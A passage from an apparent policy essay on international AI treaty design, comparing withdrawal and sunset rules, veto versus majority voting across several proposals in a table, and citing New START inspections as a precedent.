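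Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not solve this, because a state could then try to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden progress might qualify. That seems doubtful, because the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the negotiators of an AI treaty will have discussed this one.

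The rule for ending the limits matters as much as the rule for leaving. If the treaty expires unless everyone renews it, a single state can end it by refusing. If the limits last until everyone agrees to relax them, a single state can keep them in place, and a state that is falling behind might do so even if AI had become safe. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when to end the limits. But the experts might weigh unemployment or human extinction differently from the governments, and governments might not sign a treaty that gave experts so much power.

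### Two vetoes or a majority

The table shows who could stop each design at four points. "In practice" marks a practical veto.

| Design | Adoption | Entry into force | Technical changes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | United States or China, in practice | United States or China, in practice | Either of them, by rule | Either can block a challenge inspection; neither can stop the other from acting alone |
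| Treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* | No rule given; a large conference would need two thirds | Every negotiating state, by default | No single state | No state in advance; a nuclear power, in practice |
| Council of Europe convention | Already adopted | No single state | Any party, if the change needs an amendment | Each party enforces it at home |
| Framework convention with protocols | Depends on the forum | No single state, if it needs only a number of ratifications | Depends on the rule for protocols | Left to the protocols |
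| Amodei's coalition | United States, in practice | United States, in practice | United States, in practice | China can resist from outside |
| General Assembly resolution | No single state | Binds nobody | Binds nobody | Binds nobody |
| US–China dialogue | Either | Either | Either | Either |

Two governments can negotiate faster than two hundred, which may be the best argument for the council of two. Once the treaty exists, though, a council that decides by majority is likely to act faster than one that needs consensus. If each member independently supports a proposal with probability 0.8, a council of two that needs consensus passes it 64 per cent of the time, while a council of fifteen that decides by majority passes it more than 99 per cent of the time. A council of five in which each member has a veto passes it only 33 per cent of the time. American and Chinese views on AI may well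 be opposed rather than independent, in which case 64 per cent is too high.

Majority rule also looks fairer to most countries. Under the two-power design, nearly every state would accept limits, inspections and a foreign power's approval of its training runs without voting on any of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states can resent such an arrangement for a long time, but also that most may sign it anyway if they fear the alternative enough. But if each state has one vote, council members with no advanced AI could set limits that cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars and themselves almost nothing.

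The two vetoes are better for compliance than majority voting, at least at first, because a government is more likely to obey a limit it agreed to than one it voted against. An outvoted United States could leave the treaty. Majority decisions on the training limit might therefore be quick and well supported and still not change what the leading companies do. But each power can also use its veto to protect itself when it cheats.

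A treaty can allow vetoes on some decisions and not others. In an AI treaty, the United States and China could each keep a veto over new limits but give up the right to block inspections. The United States and Russia accepted this for their nuclear forces in the New START treaty of 2010, which let each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory without a council's approval. Inspections went on for about nine years before stopping during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.
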